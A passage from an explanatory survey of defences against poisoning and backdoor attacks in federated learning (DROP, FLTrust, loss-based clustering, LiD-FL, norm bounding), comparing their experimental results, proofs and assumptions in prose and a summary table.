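| Full DROP | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Without distillation, and so without the clean data, the grouping and the scores were enough on CIFAR-10, even though about one round in 14 had a malicious majority. On CINIC-10, where such rounds were about as common, they failed completely, although they had held the attack's success rate to 0.5% when 20% of clients were malicious. One possible reason is that each client took part in only a fifth of the rounds, compared with half on CIFAR-10, so the scores separated the two groups more slowly. The images also differ between the datasets, so the experiment can't establish whether participation was the cause.

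Distillation protected the model on CINIC-10 but made it less accurate. With 40% malicious clients, accuracy on clean images fell from 86% without a defence to 71% with DROP on CIFAR-10, and from 74% to 65% on CINIC-10. Accuracy on EMNIST did not fall.

The method's main weakness is unevenly distributed data. With 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 1.3% of the time when all clients had the same mix of images and 80.6% when the mix varied slightly. With more variation, the rate was 93.0%, higher than the 86.3% without any defence. EMNIST was easier, with rates of at most 16.5%. Real clients almost always have different data, so the low success rates on CIFAR-10 are unlikely to carry over to a similar task in practice.

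The server may also permanently ban clients with very high scores, which changes the make-up of all later cohorts. Suppose that 40 of 100 clients are malicious and that bans remove 30 attackers and five honest clients. Ten attackers then remain among 65 clients, and the chance that at least half of a ten-client cohort is malicious falls from 36% to about 0.5%.

A server that bans clients has to infer from their behaviour which ones are malicious, whereas *FLIP* fixed the ratio of honest to malicious clients in each round of its experiments. The server can be wrong, and it never achieves a chosen ratio. If attackers dominate several early rounds, it may ban honest clients and raise the attackers' share. A banned attacker can also rejoin under a new name unless the system checks identities. If a phone takes part only two or three times, the server has hardly any behaviour to judge it by.

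### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server that has its own reliable data can judge updates without relying on an honest majority. FLTrust (Cao et al., 2021) trains the model on a small clean dataset at the server to produce a reference update. It then gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to the reference, and rescales the updates so that none can dominate by size. Even if nine of ten clients push the model away from the reference, the tenth can still determine the result.

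The direction of an update doesn't reliably reveal a backdoor, though, because a client that poisons a small part of its data sends an update that points almost the same way as an honest one. When Syros and colleagues tested FLTrust with 40% of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three datasets. It succeeded nearly as often on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 with 20% malicious, so rounds with a malicious majority were not the main cause of its success.

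In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the loss of each client's model on the trusted data. The worse a model does, the higher its loss. The server uses k-means clustering to sort the losses into a low group and a high group, then averages the models in the low group. If the losses are 0.4, 0.5, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4, it keeps the first two models, although they are the minority. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers.

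Kritharakis and colleagues explain why this can work with a simplified version, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss:

1. At least one client is honest, so the lowest loss on the trusted data is no higher than the average loss of the honest clients' models there.
2. Suppose that the loss on the trusted data is always within ε of the true loss, the one on all the data the model should handle.
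3. The chosen model's true loss is then at most 2ε above the average true loss of the honest models. One ε covers the error in measuring the chosen model, and the other covers the error in measuring the honest ones.

An attacker can therefore win only by sending a model that does about as well as the honest ones. A backdoored model does this on clean data, so the argument doesn't rule out backdoors. It also doesn't directly apply to the version Kritharakis and colleagues tested, which averages the whole low group.

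In the experiments, five of ten clients became malicious in round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10, the new method's average accuracy after that point was about 65% under each of three attacks (swapped labels, reversed updates and added noise), compared with 67% without an attack. The median's accuracy was 33%, 2% and 14%, respectively. Multi-Krum did as well as the new method on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 50% on MNIST when attackers swapped labels, while the new method reached 98%.

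Five attackers among ten clients is an even split, so the experiments don't test the paper's claim that the method also works when attackers outnumber honest clients. The argument above gives reason to think it would. All ten clients took part in every round, and Kritharakis and colleagues leave client sampling to future work.

Sampling should rarely make the method fail, since it judges each round separately and needs only one honest client per round. If 40% of a large population is malicious, at least half of a ten-client cohort is malicious in 37% of rounds, but the cohort is entirely malicious in only about one round in 9,500. Even then, the server could keep the old model if all the new ones are worse.

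The trusted data requirement is the harder condition to meet. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server had about 5,000 images from the same source as the clients' data, as many as each client held. An operator building a model for hospital scans or private messages may have no comparable data, which is often the reason for using federated learning. If the trusted data represent only some of the clients, models from the others may have high losses and end up in the rejected group. *FedVal* also scores updates with the server's own data, so it depends on the same condition.

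### Keeping several models

The argument that no rule can withstand a malicious majority assumes that the server must give a single answer. If five clients send 1 and five send 100, a server that may keep both numbers is certain to have the right one. LiD-FL applies this idea to whole models. It keeps a list of them and guarantees, under certain conditions, that at least one is good. A round goes as follows:

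1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model and returns it, and the server adds the result to the list.
3. The server sends the whole list to all clients. Each honest client tests every model on its own data and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The list has to be long enough that attackers can't vote out every good model. Suppose it normally holds k models, so there are k + 1 candidates during the vote, and a share h of all clients is honest. If all honest clients vote for the same model, attackers can have it removed only by giving each of the other k models at least as many votes. This takes a share kh of all votes, and attackers have only 1 − h, so they fail if kh > 1 − h, or k + 1 > 1/h. Setting k to 1/h, rounded down to a whole number, is therefore enough. If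 the honest clients split their votes between several models, the server removes at most one of these, so another survives.

If 40% of clients are honest, a list of two models is enough to include the good one. Of 100 votes, the good model gets 40. To push it off the list, the attackers would have to give two other models at least 40 votes each, and they have only 60. When most clients are honest, one model is enough. The server has to know the minimum share of honest clients to choose the length of the list, but that minimum can be well below one half.

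The method learns slowly. A round is certain to make progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability h/k. With 40% honest clients and two models, that is one round in five, and each such round uses only one client's update. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several clients' updates with robust aggregation rules, and report better results from a preliminary test.

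In the main tests of LiD-FL, 21 of 35 clients were malicious. On FEMNIST, a neural network trained with LiD-FL reached 71–73% accuracy under all six attacks when malicious clients voted for the worst model. When they voted at random among all the models except the best, accuracy fell to 60% under one attack and stayed at or above 69% under the others. Plain averaging, the median and two other defences each fell to 5% or less under at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, LiD-FL exceeded 50% under five of the attacks, while the other methods stayed below 30%.

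These results come from clients with similar data, as the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that honest clients judge models reliably and that the loss function is of a simple type that neural networks don't have. With 40% honest clients and two models, each estimate of a model's loss must be accurate to within a set margin more than 94% of the time. Like the server's loss check, voters who test models on clean data can't detect a backdoor, and none of the six attacks planted one.

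LiD-FL avoids the problem of malicious cohorts only because every client votes in every round. With a list of two models, one client trains and the server sends three models to all the others for a vote. This is feasible with 35 clients but not with millions of phones. If only a random sample of clients voted, the honest share of voters would vary from round to round, and the list would have to be longer to allow for samples with too few honest clients.

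### What each defence assumes in place of the round bound

| Defence | Share of attackers in the population | Each round | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Low enough for honest updates to prevail over time; no exact limit | No limit on attackers | A maximum length that suits honest updates |
| Clipping of gradient differences | Below a known limit, itself below half | No limit in small rounds; attackers in the minority in large ones | Occasional large rounds; gradients that change at a limited rate |
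| Delayed momentum (DeMoA) | Below half; far lower in the theorem when few clients take part | No limit | Clients that return and keep their identities; one stored vector per client |
| Penalty scores (DROP) | Below half | Honest majority in most rounds | Clients that return and keep their identities; similar data; a few clean examples for distillation |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit | Some honest clients | Trusted data that represent the clients |
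| Loss-based clustering | No fixed limit | At least one honest client | Trusted data that represent the clients; similar data |
| Several models (LiD-FL) | Any, if the server knows a lower limit on the honest share | One client trains and all clients vote | Similar data; reliable tests by honest clients |

For a system with millions of phones, the requirements in the first row are the easiest to meet. Norm bounding needs no client history, no trusted data and no large rounds. It can also work under secure aggregation, as in Gboard, but only against attackers who can't alter the phone's software. The other defences, at least in their published forms, require the server to see individual updates or models. Secure aggregation would be pointless in LiD-FL, because only one client trains in each round and there are no other updates to hide its own among.
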